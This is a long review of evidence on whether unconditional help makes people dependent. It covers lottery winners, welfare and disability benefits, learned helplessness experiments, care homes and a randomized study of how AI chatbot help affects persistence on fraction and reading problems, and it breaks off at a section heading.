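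Money doesn't always help children this much. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini et al., 2016) found that Swedish parents' lottery wins made almost no difference to their children's school results or skills. Swedish children already have good schools and health care whatever their parents earn, while many of the Cherokee families were poor. Neither result supports the idea that reliable family money harms children, at least in the amounts these families received.

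### Putting the estimates on one scale

Holtz-Eakin's team counted people leaving work, and Jones and Marinescu measured jobs across a whole state, so cents per dollar can't serve as a common measure. The studies can instead be compared by how much the share of people with work falls for each $100,000 of wealth. A permanent dividend is converted to the lump sum that would pay for it. An Alaskan in her forties who gets $1,500 a year for life is about as well off as someone who won $35,000.

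| Study | Size of the windfall | Change in share working, per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US lotteries (Golosov) | median about $44,000 after tax | −3.7 points |
| Swedish lotteries (Cesarini) | almost 1,500 prizes above $140,000 | −1.4 points |
| Inheritances (Holtz-Eakin) | about $150,000 in 1980s money, or some $335,000 in 2016 money | about −5 points, if 5% of small heirs stop work |
| Alaska (Jones and Marinescu) | $1,500 a year, worth about $35,000 | none detected |

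The inheritance figure would change in proportion to the 5% I assumed. It is still roughly similar to the American lottery estimate, so heirs probably respond much like other people who come into money.

The Alaskan evidence is also consistent with the lottery studies. The American lottery estimate implies that a $35,000 windfall would reduce the share of people with work by about 1.3 percentage points, and the Swedish one implies half a point. A comparison of one state with a mixture of others could easily miss a change that small. The Alaskan evidence does count against the collapse in work that critics of a universal payment tend to fear.

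All of these sums are far below help that would meet every need. The average prize in Golosov's data was worth about $8,000 a year, which few Americans could live on. Only the 43 big winners in Massachusetts could buy everything they needed, and two-thirds of them had no earnings six years later, although 40% had been over 55 when they won. But they still had to look after their health, bring up their children and find ways to fill their time, and they paid other people for whatever they didn't do themselves.

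## Welfare dependency in adults and across generations

Unlike lottery winnings, which people keep whether or not they work, welfare usually goes only to people who are poor, raising children alone or too ill to work, and stops when that changes. This makes it an indirect test of unconditional help, but official records and long-running surveys follow claimants and their children for decades, which very few cash trials have done.

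### Murray's case against welfare

In *Losing Ground* (1984), the American writer Charles Murray argued that welfare had harmed the people who received it. He mainly criticized Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which paid cash to poor families, most of them headed by single mothers.

Murray thought poor people had always responded sensibly to their circumstances, and that governments had changed those circumstances for the worse in the 1960s. "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead," he wrote. He argued that welfare reduced people's effort while they received it and did long-term damage that the payments hid from them.

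Murray's best-known illustration is an imaginary Pennsylvania couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are young, poor and expecting a baby. In 1960 Phyllis could get about $70 a week from AFDC (in 1984 dollars), but only if she didn't live with Harold. If they married and he took a minimum-wage job, they would have $124 a week. By 1970 benefits were worth about as much as a minimum-wage job, and the Supreme Court had struck down the rule against living with a man. In Murray's telling, Phyllis could now have both Harold and the benefits, as long as they didn't marry. He added, in a passage of his book reproduced on the website Mormonr, that the new rules encouraged people to move in and out of work more than to stay permanently unemployed.

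Murray's main statistic was "latent poverty," the share of people who would be poor without government payments. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Are we Losing Ground?* (1985), it fell from about a third in the 1950s to 18% in 1968, then rose to 22% by 1980 while spending on the poor grew.

As a thought experiment, Murray proposed scrapping all federal welfare for working-age people. He then restored unemployment insurance and accepted that hungry children should have food. In *Saving the Poor from Welfare*, a Reason excerpt from the book, he writes that a national programme can avoid doing more harm than good only under tight conditions.

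Murray's example of Harold and Phyllis is a poor guide to unconditional help, because the welfare rules penalise the couple for marrying and for reporting Harold's earnings. A flat grant to each of them would not. Part of Murray's argument still applies, since he also thought that Harold would rather loaf than work in a laundry, and a grant might let him do so.

### What the critics said

In a 1985 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, the sociologist Christopher Jencks argued that poor people had in fact become better off. Official poverty figures left out food stamps, subsidised housing and public health insurance. When Jencks counted the money these programmes saved people, he estimated that poverty had fallen from 18% in 1965 to 10% in 1980, although the economy was weak for much of that time.

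Latent poverty also rose for reasons that have little to do with idleness. A retired widow whose only income is Social Security counts as latently poor, and Social Security pensions became much more generous in this period. Sheldon Danziger and Peter Gottschalk, of the Institute for Research on Poverty, pointed out that unemployment was rising too. They estimated that the growth of AFDC and food stamps between 1960 and 1972 would have reduced work by only 2.2 hours a week.

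The timing is more of a problem for Murray's argument. AFDC and food stamps together were worth about $577 a month to a family of four in 1972 and only $495 in 1980, after inflation. If benefits were keeping young men out of work, their unemployment should have fallen as benefits shrank. In Murray's own data, it rose among young black men, the group he was most worried about.

The policy analyst Robert Greenstein objected that Pennsylvania paid more in welfare than most states, and that Murray had counted food stamps as income for the couple on welfare but not for the working couple, who could also get them. In some southern states, a minimum-wage job paid almost twice as much as welfare in 1970.

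David Ellwood and Mary Jo Bane tested the claim about single motherhood. In 1984 AFDC paid a family of four $120 a month in Mississippi and $676 in New York, yet births outside marriage were no more common in the more generous states, and they did not consistently rise when a state raised its benefits. Murray replied that every state had already passed a threshold, the level of benefits at which a single woman could just afford to keep her baby. Comparing states that are all above a threshold can't show what would happen below it, so his reply is hard to refute or confirm. The threshold would have to be very low, since Mississippi paid $120 a month.

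Ellwood and Bane did find that higher benefits let single mothers move out of their parents' homes and led to more divorces. Jencks welcomed both. He imagined Murray's Phyllis ten years into her marriage, with three children and a husband, Harold, who drinks and beats her. In a state with low benefits, she must stay with him or abandon the children, but generous benefits would let her take them and leave. Murray's statistic would count her as dependent only after she left, although she had relied on Harold's wages all along. If agency includes decision-making power inside the household, AFDC probably gave some women more agency.

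Murray conceded in *Are the Poor ‘Losing Ground’?* (1985) that his book *Losing Ground* contained too many speculative interpretations to be airtight proof, but maintained that his critics had not disproved it. The dispute was mostly about national trends, and many things besides welfare changed in America between 1965 and 1980.

### Short stays and long stays

Part of the disagreement about dependency comes from whether people count everyone who starts receiving welfare or everyone receiving it at a given time. Imagine a hospital ward that admits ten patients every Monday. Nine go home after a week and one stays for 21 weeks. On a typical day the ward holds nine short-stay patients and 21 long-stay ones. So 90% of the patients admitted leave within a week, but 70% of those in the ward on a typical day are long-stay patients.

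In 1983, Bane and Ellwood found the same pattern in AFDC. *Determinants of Welfare Entry and Exit by Young Women* (Klawitter, Plotnick and Edwards, 1996) reports their finding that most people received payments for two years or less, but a sizable group stayed for many years and accounted for most of the spending. Defenders and critics of welfare could each quote the part that suits them.

A third figure counts only the time families had spent on welfare so far, so it doesn't contradict the other two. HHS, the US health department, reported that about half of the families on AFDC at a given time had been on it for no more than two years. Similarly, a long-stay patient in the hospital ward, asked in her second week how long she had been there, would answer "two weeks" even though she had nineteen still to go.

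Short stays on welfare can also make people look more independent than they are. *Ending Welfare* (1995) reports that half of all families who started on AFDC left within one or two years, but many came back. City Journal's *A Vicious Cycle* describes LaDonna Pavetti's finding that almost 40% of women who left welfare for work returned within a year and almost 70% within five. Ellwood and Bane later divided recipients into short-termers, long-termers and "cyclers", who move on and off welfare. The National Academies note that cyclers may accumulate enough time on welfare to count as long-termers.

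The longer people had been on AFDC, the less likely they were to leave. This doesn't show that welfare changed them, because the same pattern appears if people differ from the start. Suppose 100 women start receiving AFDC at the same time. Half have a 60% chance of leaving in any year, and the other half, who have little schooling and several small children, have a 10% chance. In the first year, 35% of the group leave. In the second year, 25% of the remaining women leave, and in the third year 18% do, although no woman's chances have changed.

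*Duration of Public Assistance Receipt* tried to separate the two explanations with survey data on young Americans. After adjusting for differences between people, including ones the survey didn't record, it found that the chance of leaving for good declined with time on AFDC. This is some evidence that long receipt itself makes leaving harder, though the adjustment for unrecorded differences depends heavily on the statistical model. It also found that long-term recipients tended to have never married and to have no high school diploma, little work experience and more than two children.

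Klawitter and colleagues used a survey that had questioned girls aged 14 to 16 in 1979, when almost none of them had claimed welfare. About 15% had received AFDC by the age of 25. As teenagers, these girls had been slightly more willing than the others to take various jobs at $2.50 an hour, and their sense of control over their lives had been about the same. They were much more likely to have grown up poor (34% against 10%), and they scored worse on tests. Girls from poor families may have accepted low pay because they expected nothing better, so their answers don't prove a stronger work ethic, but they do make it hard to argue that future claimants started out lazier. The level of benefits in a girl's state also had little to do with whether she went on welfare.

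### How much do withdrawal rates explain?

AFDC cut benefits by much of what recipients earned, which might explain why so few of them worked. Jencks gives the example of Sharon, who worked full-time in a laundry in 1970 and took home $250 a month. Her cousin Phyllis, who lived in Oregon and didn't work, got $225. A 1967 rule let welfare offices ignore the first $30 of earnings and a third of the rest, so Sharon could claim another $78, for a total of $328. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to replace this rule for regular workers with one that cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar earned.

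If benefit withdrawal were the main obstacle to work, these changes should have led single mothers to work noticeably more after 1967 and less after 1981. The economist Robert Moffitt reviewed the research in 1992 and found that their work barely responded to either change. He still concluded that AFDC as a whole reduced recipients' hours, by between a tenth and a half in the studies he reviewed. But most recipients would have remained poor even if they had worked those extra hours.

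Much larger incentives did have an effect. In the 1990s, Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a randomized trial in New Brunswick and British Columbia, offered a subsidy to single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year. To qualify, they had to leave welfare and find a full-time job of at least 30 hours a week within a year. The project then paid half the difference between their earnings and a target for up to three years. In New Brunswick the target was about C$30,000, so a parent earning C$14,000 received about C$8,000 more.

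Just over a year after the trial began, about twice as many parents in the subsidy group as in the comparison group were working full-time. Many parents who would count as long-term dependants could therefore hold a full-time job when it paid enough. The gap then shrank, and it had nearly disappeared soon after the subsidies ran out. David Card and Dean Hyslop re-analysed the trial in 2005 and found no lasting effect on wages and little or no lasting effect on welfare receipt.

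Reformers had hoped that a few years of work would give people skills and habits that would keep them in jobs, but as the fading result shows, it mostly didn't. The opposite theory, that a few years on welfare destroys the habit of work, also looks weaker, since these parents took jobs quickly when the terms improved and stopped working when the terms worsened. They seem to have responded to what work paid at the time.

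### The 1996 reform

The United States tried something closer to Murray's remedy in 1996, when Congress replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Families no longer had a right to help. Most adults had to work or prepare for work, and states could cut off families who broke the rules. Federal money could support adults for at most five years over their lives, and some states set limits as short as two years.

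The number of people on AFDC, and later on its replacement, TANF, fell by 67% between 1994 and 2012 (Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak, 2021, *Welfare Reform and the Intergenerational Transmission of Dependence*). The share of children in poor families who received support fell from more than seven in ten under AFDC to just over two in ten under TANF two decades later. More single mothers went to work, and their earnings rose. The strong economy of the late 1990s explains much of the early change, and Congress had also expanded tax credits for low-paid workers. Still, James Ziliak reviewed the research and concluded that the reform itself had contributed significantly to the rise in work.

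Murray's side can fairly cite this as evidence that some people on welfare could have worked more. But Ziliak also found that among the poorer half of single mothers, total income after taxes and benefits fell, because they lost more in benefits than they gained in pay. The libertarian Cato Institute, which favoured cutting welfare, judged that the reform had reduced the number of people on welfare but had not made former recipients self-sufficient.

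Researchers disagree about what happened to the very poorest. In *Why the Very Poor Have Become Poorer*, a review of Kathryn Edin and Luke Shaefer's *$2.00 a Day*, Jencks (2016) blames deliberate political choices for leaving extremely poor families worse off than in 1969. Edin and Shaefer estimated from survey data that the number of families with almost no cash income had grown sharply since the reform. Bruce Meyer and colleagues later checked survey answers against tax and benefit records. They found that over 90% of the households that appeared to live on less than $2 a person a day were not that poor, mostly because they had unreported earnings or received food stamps and other help. Extreme poverty is therefore much rarer than the surveys suggest, but this doesn't contradict the finding that many poor single mothers lost income.

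### Making food and health care conditional on work

The same 1996 law limited food stamps, now called SNAP, for adults without children or disabilities. They can receive only three months of help in three years unless they work or train for about 80 hours a month. The rule originally stopped at age 50, which lets researchers compare people just under 50 with people just over it.

Using records from Virginia, Colin Gray and colleagues reported in 2023 that SNAP's work requirement reduced participation in the program by 53% among the people it covered. They found no effect on employment, though a few estimates suggested slightly higher earnings. Homeless people were especially likely to lose benefits.

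Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018 for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Recipients had to report 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. About 18,000 people lost their insurance within months, before a judge stopped the policy. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people in Arkansas and neighbouring states and found no increase in employment. Over 95% of the people the rule covered already met the requirement or qualified for an exemption, so most of the losses probably came from confusion and paperwork. Under such a rule, a cleaner who works 35 hours a week can lose her insurance because she has no internet connection to report her hours.

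Congress nevertheless expanded both kinds of rule in the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025. The SNAP limit now covers people up to age 64 and parents whose youngest child is at least 14. By January 2027, most adults who got Medicaid through its expansion under the Affordable Care Act will have to show 80 hours of activity a month, though states can start sooner. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Medicaid rule to leave about five million more people without insurance by 2034.

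The number of people on food aid has fallen since the law passed, which supporters have welcomed. Enrollment also fell in Virginia and Arkansas, but researchers found no increase in work there. Employment records are needed to tell whether more people are working this time, and the Medicaid rule is too new to have produced many.

### Norway's randomly assigned judges

Children whose parents received welfare are more likely to receive it themselves. That alone doesn't show that parents pass on a habit of welfare use, because families also share poverty, poor health and local schools. In *Family Welfare Cultures*, Dahl, Kostol and Mogstad (2013) separated these influences in Norway's disability insurance system.

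Norwegians who are refused disability insurance can appeal, and the system assigns their cases to judges at random. According to a study summarized in Microeconomic Insights, judges allow about 15% of appeals on average, but a strict judge allows 9% and a lenient one 22%. Two fathers with equally bad backs may therefore get different decisions by chance. The researchers looked at whether the applicants' adult children later claimed disability insurance.

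About 2.5% of the children whose parents had a strict judge were on disability insurance five years later, compared with roughly 3% of those whose parents had a lenient one. The judge changed the outcome for only about 13 families in 100, so this half-point gap implies that a successful appeal raised the child's chance of claiming by around four percentage points. The full estimate, which uses every judge, is six points after five years and 12 after ten. Without the parent's success, only about 1% of these children would have been on the benefit.

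This is the best evidence that parents receiving help can make their children more likely to receive it. The children were also less likely to work or go into higher education, so they did more than swap one source of income for another.

Children whose parents won their appeals were more likely to apply for disability benefits themselves, and tended to report the same type of disorder as the parent. They were no more likely to receive ordinary cash welfare, and a neighbour getting disability benefits made little difference. All the parents had applied and appealed, so the children probably didn't differ in what they knew about the procedure. Dahl and colleagues suggest that children whose parents won came to believe a claim could succeed, or felt less ashamed of making one.

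Those explanations are narrower than Murray's. A general loss of initiative should have increased the use of other benefits too. Some of the children may also have been ill, and learned from a parent's case that it was worth applying. The study can't show how many of the extra claims were justified. It also covers only borderline cases, often involving mental illness or muscle and joint pain, and the researchers warn that their findings are specific to this setting. Any judge would grant the benefit to a parent who has lost both legs, so randomly assigning judges can't show how the benefit affects that family.

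### Dutch and American reforms

Dahl and Gielen (2018), in *Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance*, looked for the same effect in the Netherlands after the government cut disability benefits. In 1993 it re-examined people already receiving them and applied stricter rules to those under 45. Many lost some or all of their benefit, while slightly older people kept theirs.

The children of the younger claimants were 11% less likely to claim disability insurance as adults, and they earned about 2% more. They also stayed in education longer and were less likely to go to prison. These results challenge the case for generous benefits, because the children did better after their families lost help. But the average family hardly became poorer. Lex Borghans, Anne Gielen and Erzo Luttmer found that for each euro of benefit they lost, claimants earned about 62 cents more and drew about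 30 cents more from other programmes.

In the United States, Hartley and colleagues followed pairs of mothers and daughters in a survey that began in 1968. To separate the effect of welfare from that of poverty, they used differences in how much states paid when the daughters were aged 12 to 18. This method works only if benefit levels affected daughters solely through their mothers' decision to claim. That is doubtful, because larger payments also help families buy better food and live in safer neighbourhoods.

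"Welfare Reform and the Intergenerational Transmission of Dependence" estimated that a mother's use of cash welfare (AFDC or TANF) raised her daughter's chance of using it by at least 25 percentage points, and that the 1996 reform cut this effect by at least half. But when food stamps and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for poor people with disabilities, were included, the link between mothers and daughters was as strong as before, because the daughters had switched programmes. The reform made them no less likely to be poor and no more likely to have jobs. If a culture of welfare had been holding them back, weakening the link to cash welfare should have helped them more than this.

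In a later paper, *Childhood Welfare Exposure and Economic Outcomes for Adult Daughters and Sons*, Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2025) asked whether spending more of childhood on welfare did more damage. Among people who used little welfare as adults, each extra percentage point of childhood spent on cash welfare led to about one more percentage point of early adulthood spent on some form of assistance. Among the heaviest adult users, more childhood welfare went with less adult use, which does not fit well with the theory that long exposure creates lifelong dependants.

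Among daughters with low earnings, those who had spent more of their childhood on welfare worked fewer hours and earned less. Each extra percentage point of childhood spent on welfare reduced their earnings, measured as a percentage of the poverty line, by one to two points. Sons earned slightly less an hour, but their total earnings did not fall significantly. A damaged work ethic doesn't explain this difference very well, since sons and daughters grew up in the same kinds of household. The difference may have arisen because daughters were more likely to become single parents and could therefore expect to qualify for cash welfare.

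### Taking benefits away at 18

If help weakens people, taking it away early should make them more self-reliant. The economist Manasi Deshpande tested this by studying American teenagers who received SSI because of a disability. Before 1996, most kept it as adults. That year's welfare reform required a review, under the stricter adult rules, of everyone who turned 18 after 22 August, and many lost the benefit. Deshpande could compare teenagers who turned 18 just before and just after that date because they were otherwise much alike.

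Deshpande reported in 2016 that the young people who lost SSI replaced only a third of the money with earnings. Those who stayed off it earned about $4,400 a year on average, and over the next 16 years they lost about $76,000 in total income (in present value) compared with those who kept the benefit. In a second study, she and Michael Mueller-Smith found that removal increased criminal charges by 20% over two decades, mostly for offences that bring in money, such as theft and fraud. Enforcement and prison cost almost as much as the government saved on benefits.

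Some of these young people worked more after losing SSI, so the benefit had discouraged work to some degree. But most of them were far from able to support themselves without it. Years of receiving SSI could have contributed to that, as could the disabilities that had qualified them for it. The comparison can't separate the two because both groups had received SSI throughout childhood.

Parents reacted differently. Deshpande found that when a younger child lost SSI, parents raised their earnings enough to replace roughly all of the lost money. The benefit had evidently let them work less without losing the ability to work more. Perhaps some had used the time to look after the child.

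### Money in childhood

Studies of children whose families received more help mostly find that the children grew up more capable. The oldest programme studied is mothers' pensions, which American states paid to poor mothers without husbands between 1911 and 1935. Anna Aizer, Shari Eli, Joseph Ferrie and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2016) traced the sons of women who had applied and compared those whose mothers were accepted with those whose mothers were turned down.

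Sons of mothers accepted for aid lived about a year longer than sons of rejected mothers, had about a third of a year more schooling and earned around 14% more as young men. Officials often rejected women because they were less needy, so their sons probably had a better start, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

Food stamps reached American counties one by one between 1961 and 1975, so children born in the same year in neighbouring counties could have very different access. Hilary Hoynes, Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach and Douglas Almond (2016) found that early access improved health in adulthood, and that women who had it were more likely to be economically self-sufficient. Martha Bailey and colleagues studied the same rollout using records on millions of people and found small gains in education, self-sufficiency and lifespan, and slightly less imprisonment.

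Hoynes and Schanzenbach found that single mothers worked less after food stamps arrived in their county, as the income effect predicts. But children in the same programme later depended on the state a little less. So a mother working less is a poor predictor of whether help will weaken her family in the long run.

These studies seem to contradict Hartley's findings on AFDC, perhaps partly because their methods differ. Most of them measure the effect of having access to help, while Hartley's team tried to measure the effect of actually taking it. The child's age may also matter. The food-stamp gains came mainly from help before age five, when better nutrition probably matters most, while Hartley's first study relied on benefit levels during the teenage years.

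Baby's First Years is an American trial of unconditional cash in early childhood. From 2018, researchers recruited 1,000 low-income mothers in hospitals in four areas soon after they gave birth, and randomly assigned each to get $333 or $20 a month. The larger payments continued for more than six years. At age four, children in the two groups performed about the same in tests of language, attention and behaviour. A sign of faster brain activity at age one had not lasted. Overall, mothers in the two groups worked about the same amount.

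The results disappointed people who had expected a gift of $4,000 a year to change children's development, but they showed no sign of harm. Pandemic relief reached both groups during the trial and may have hidden some of the benefit. The children are still too young for anyone to know whether they will work or claim benefits as adults.

### Having to prove that you can't work

The strongest evidence that dependency passes from parents to children comes from disability insurance, which is about as conditional as a cash benefit can be. The programmes in this debate differ mainly in what recipients have to show to be paid.

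| Programme | Who gets it | What can end or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| AFDC, before 1996 | Poor families with children, mostly single mothers | Earning more, or marrying |
| TANF, since 1996 | The same families, if adults work or prepare for work | Earning more, breaking the rules, or reaching the time limit |
| Disability insurance | People who show that they can't do enough work | Showing that they can |
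| Self-Sufficiency Project | Long-term claimants who find full-time work | Losing the job, or reaching three years |
| Baby's First Years | Mothers picked by chance | Only the end of the study |

People who apply for disability insurance have to show that they can't work, so taking a part-time job while they wait can weaken their claim. In the United States, David Autor and colleagues compared applicants who had been assigned by chance to faster or slower examiners. Applicants who waited 2.1 months longer earned about 5% less in the following years. Waiting longer didn't make them richer, so the likely cause is the time they spent away from work.

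Being accepted for disability insurance has a much larger effect on borderline applicants. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) used the same random assignment of examiners to estimate that about 23% of applicants would have received a different decision from a different examiner, and that employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher two years later without the benefit. By comparison, the OpenResearch grant of $1,000 a month reduced employment by about four points. Some of the gap is probably due to the rule that stops disability payments when people earn more than a modest amount, but the two groups are also very different, and disability insurance lasts much longer and comes with health insurance.

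Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad, two of the researchers in the judge study, tested that rule separately using a Norwegian reform that let some existing claimants keep more of their benefit when they took a job. Many of the younger claimants went back to work once a job no longer put their whole payment at risk. The state had formally accepted that they couldn't work, but they had kept more ability than their claims implied.

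## Help that does the task for you: care homes, classrooms and AI assistants

A pensioner who gets an extra $300 a month still has to choose her food, buy it and cook it. If a carer brings her three meals a day instead, she does none of this, and after a year or two she may find it hard to start again. An AI that writes someone's essay helps in the same way as the carer, so experiments on this kind of help are more relevant to Yudkowsky's worry than cash trials are.

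### Learned helplessness

The best-known work on why people stop trying began with dogs. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes an experiment the two psychologists had published in 1967. They strapped eight dogs into hammocks, one at a time, and gave them painful electric shocks that each dog could stop by pressing a panel with its nose. Eight other dogs, each paired with one from the first group, got exactly the same shocks but couldn't stop them. Their shocks ended only when their partners pressed the panel. Eight more dogs got no shocks.

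A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned this as easily as the dogs that had never been shocked. Six of the eight dogs that had no control over the earlier shocks completely failed to escape. Typically, these dogs ran about for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock ended.

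Both dogs in each pair had received the same shocks, so the difference in their behavior had to come from whether they could stop the shocks. Maier and Seligman concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and so had stopped trying. Similarly, college students who had sat through a loud noise they couldn't turn off later put up with one they could have stopped by moving a hand.

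The theory has an awkward implication for unconditional help. Maier and Seligman defined control by comparing two probabilities:

An animal controls an outcome if P(outcome, if it acts) ≠ P(outcome, if it doesn't act).

A flat grant fails this test, because the recipient gets it either way. If the theory was right, free food might make an animal as passive as inescapable pain did, and in 1973 one team reported a similar effect in pigeons. Some birds earned food by pressing a pedal, while others got food whatever they did. The free-fed birds were then the slowest to learn to peck a key at feeding time. Critics objected that pigeons peck almost automatically at a light that signals food, and that the free-fed birds might have got used to standing by the food hopper. In 1974 another researcher met some of these objections with a different design, and the free-fed birds were again slower to learn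 to earn their food. The gap was larger when they had to press the pedal three times for each meal.

This is the closest laboratory parallel to the charge that handouts make people idle, but the comparison with cash is loose. The pigeons were slower to learn a new way of getting food, whereas most adults already know how to work, and someone on a flat grant can still raise her total income by working. Maier and Seligman themselves also warned that many of these experiments had other possible explanations.

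### Control as the thing learned

Half a century after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) that their original theory "got it backwards". They concluded that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged bad experiences, not something it learns, and that animals can learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mostly from rats. Shocks activate a small, serotonin-releasing area of the brainstem, which makes the rat fearful and slow to escape later. If the rat learns that it can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex quietens the brainstem area. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers switched off this prefrontal region. The rats still turned the wheel and stopped the shocks, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that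 had had no control.

Under the new theory, free food is no longer an obvious cause of helplessness, because it isn't a bad experience. A long spell of poverty is a more plausible cause, and help that ends it might make people less passive. But a theory about adversity doesn't explain why free food would slow the pigeons' learning.

The new theory also gives a better argument for restraint than the old one did. Rats that had learned to stop shocks when young were still protected eight weeks later against the effects of shocks they couldn't stop. Activating the same prefrontal region without any shocks gave no such protection, so the rats seem to have needed both the hardship and the experience of dealing with it. Baratta and colleagues suggest that a person who has only ever had positive experiences may be unable to build up this protection. Similarly, dogs raised in cages, with little control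 over anything, became helpless after a few inescapable shocks, and the effect didn't wear off.

This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of the children who never become strong, but rats are very different from people with a helpful AI. Control didn't protect female rats at all, although they learned to turn the wheel just as well as the males. Helplessness after a single session of shocks usually passed within two or three days.

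### Care homes

Care home residents can lose control of their days without anyone meaning them harm. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that some of the decline they saw in residents came from having no decisions to make. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) reports their test of this idea in a Connecticut home.

The researchers chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor to a treatment. On one floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they got a plant to look after. On the other, she stressed that the staff were responsible for them, and the nurses watered the plants. The residents with more responsibility became more active and said they were happier. Eighteen months later, about 15% of the residents on their floor had died, compared with about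 30% on the other.

This finding went into many textbooks, but it is much weaker than it looks. The researchers had miscalculated, and their published correction called the result "only marginally significant", as McKnight's reports in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The plant study had 848 citations by Google's count, but Coyne, a clinical psychologist, pointed out that the correction had only six.

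Even the corrected calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats about 90 residents as if the researchers had randomly assigned each of them separately, when they randomly assigned only two floors. If one floor had a kinder night nurse or more flu that winter, every resident there would have been affected, and a comparison of two floors can't separate that from the effect of the talk. The sample for the main results was only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51%, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. Coyne, a sharp critic of the study, adds that residents who look after plants may do better because they move around more. This experiment provides little evidence that responsibility is good for old people, though it may well be.

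From the late 1970s, the German psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied this more carefully by observing care homes and recording what residents did and how staff responded. When a resident waited for someone to wash or dress her, a carer usually came, helped and kept her company, but the staff mostly took no notice when she did these things herself. Residents were therefore more likely to get company if they needed help.

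The help behind this apparent dependency trap was far from unconditional. The carers' attention was conditional on dependence, much as a disability benefit is conditional on not working, and residents lost it by managing alone. The obvious remedy is to make the attention unconditional, so that a resident who dresses herself gets a chat as well. Baltes's team later trained carers to support self-care, and residents did more for themselves, so they had evidently kept some abilities they weren't using.

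### Fractions with a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether AI help makes people give up. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomized experiments and analysed the results of 1,058.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, which got harder as they went on. The researchers randomly assigned some participants a chatbot, GPT-5, which appeared in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. They had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button.

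| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Solved alone at the end (AI / no AI) | Skipped at the end (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a test beforehand | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7%, could be chance |
| 3: reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in experiment 1 is large, but the researchers' exclusion rule may have created much of it. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass by asking the chatbot, so they dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Suppose the AI group had the same share of weak participants, about 44 more than were dropped, and that all 44 scored zero at the end. The rest of the group would then have solved about 75% of the final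 problems, no worse than the people without AI. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility means that experiment 1 alone can't establish the effect.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in experiment 2. Everyone did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded people who got none of them right, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. People without AI also got a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could easily be chance.

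Experiment 3 used practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test, instead of fractions. Participants read two short texts and chose how the writer of one would reply to the other. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. People who had used the chatbot solved fewer questions alone and skipped more. Both differences were significant, though this was the smallest of the experiments.

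### Who gave up, and why

At the end of experiment 2, the researchers asked people with the chatbot how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Solved alone at the end | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for answers gave up most often. Liu's team take this to mean that the harm is concentrated among those who let the AI do the work, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't randomized, because participants chose how to use the chatbot. The people who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people who had no chatbot. A chatbot they hardly used can't have taught them anything, so they were probably keener or better at fractions. People who asked for answers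 may likewise have been less interested in fractions from the start. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the beginning, but that is a crude measure of motivation.

It is also unclear whether anyone lost an ability. People without AI had just worked through 11 problems, while anyone who copied the chatbot's answers had barely practised. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to an earlier one. People without AI had already solved it, or had seen the solution after getting it wrong. So some of the gap could come from one group having warmed up, even if no one got worse at fractions. Missed practice fits the results better than learned helplessness does, since the chatbot's users had just had a run of easy successes.

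Participants had no financial reason to persist, because they earned $2.60 or $3.40 for about a quarter of an hour however many problems they solved. The instructions encouraged people in the AI group to use the chatbot. Liu's team also told everybody that wrong answers carried no penalty, so that skipping a problem would show unwillingness to try rather than fear of failure. Skipping is an understandable response to those terms, and people who skipped might still persist at a task that mattered to them.

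Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI could make people less persistent. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels like hard work. People who never struggle may also never find out what they can do. The experiments don't test either explanation. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it grows or fades with months of use.

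### Classrooms, programmers and doctors

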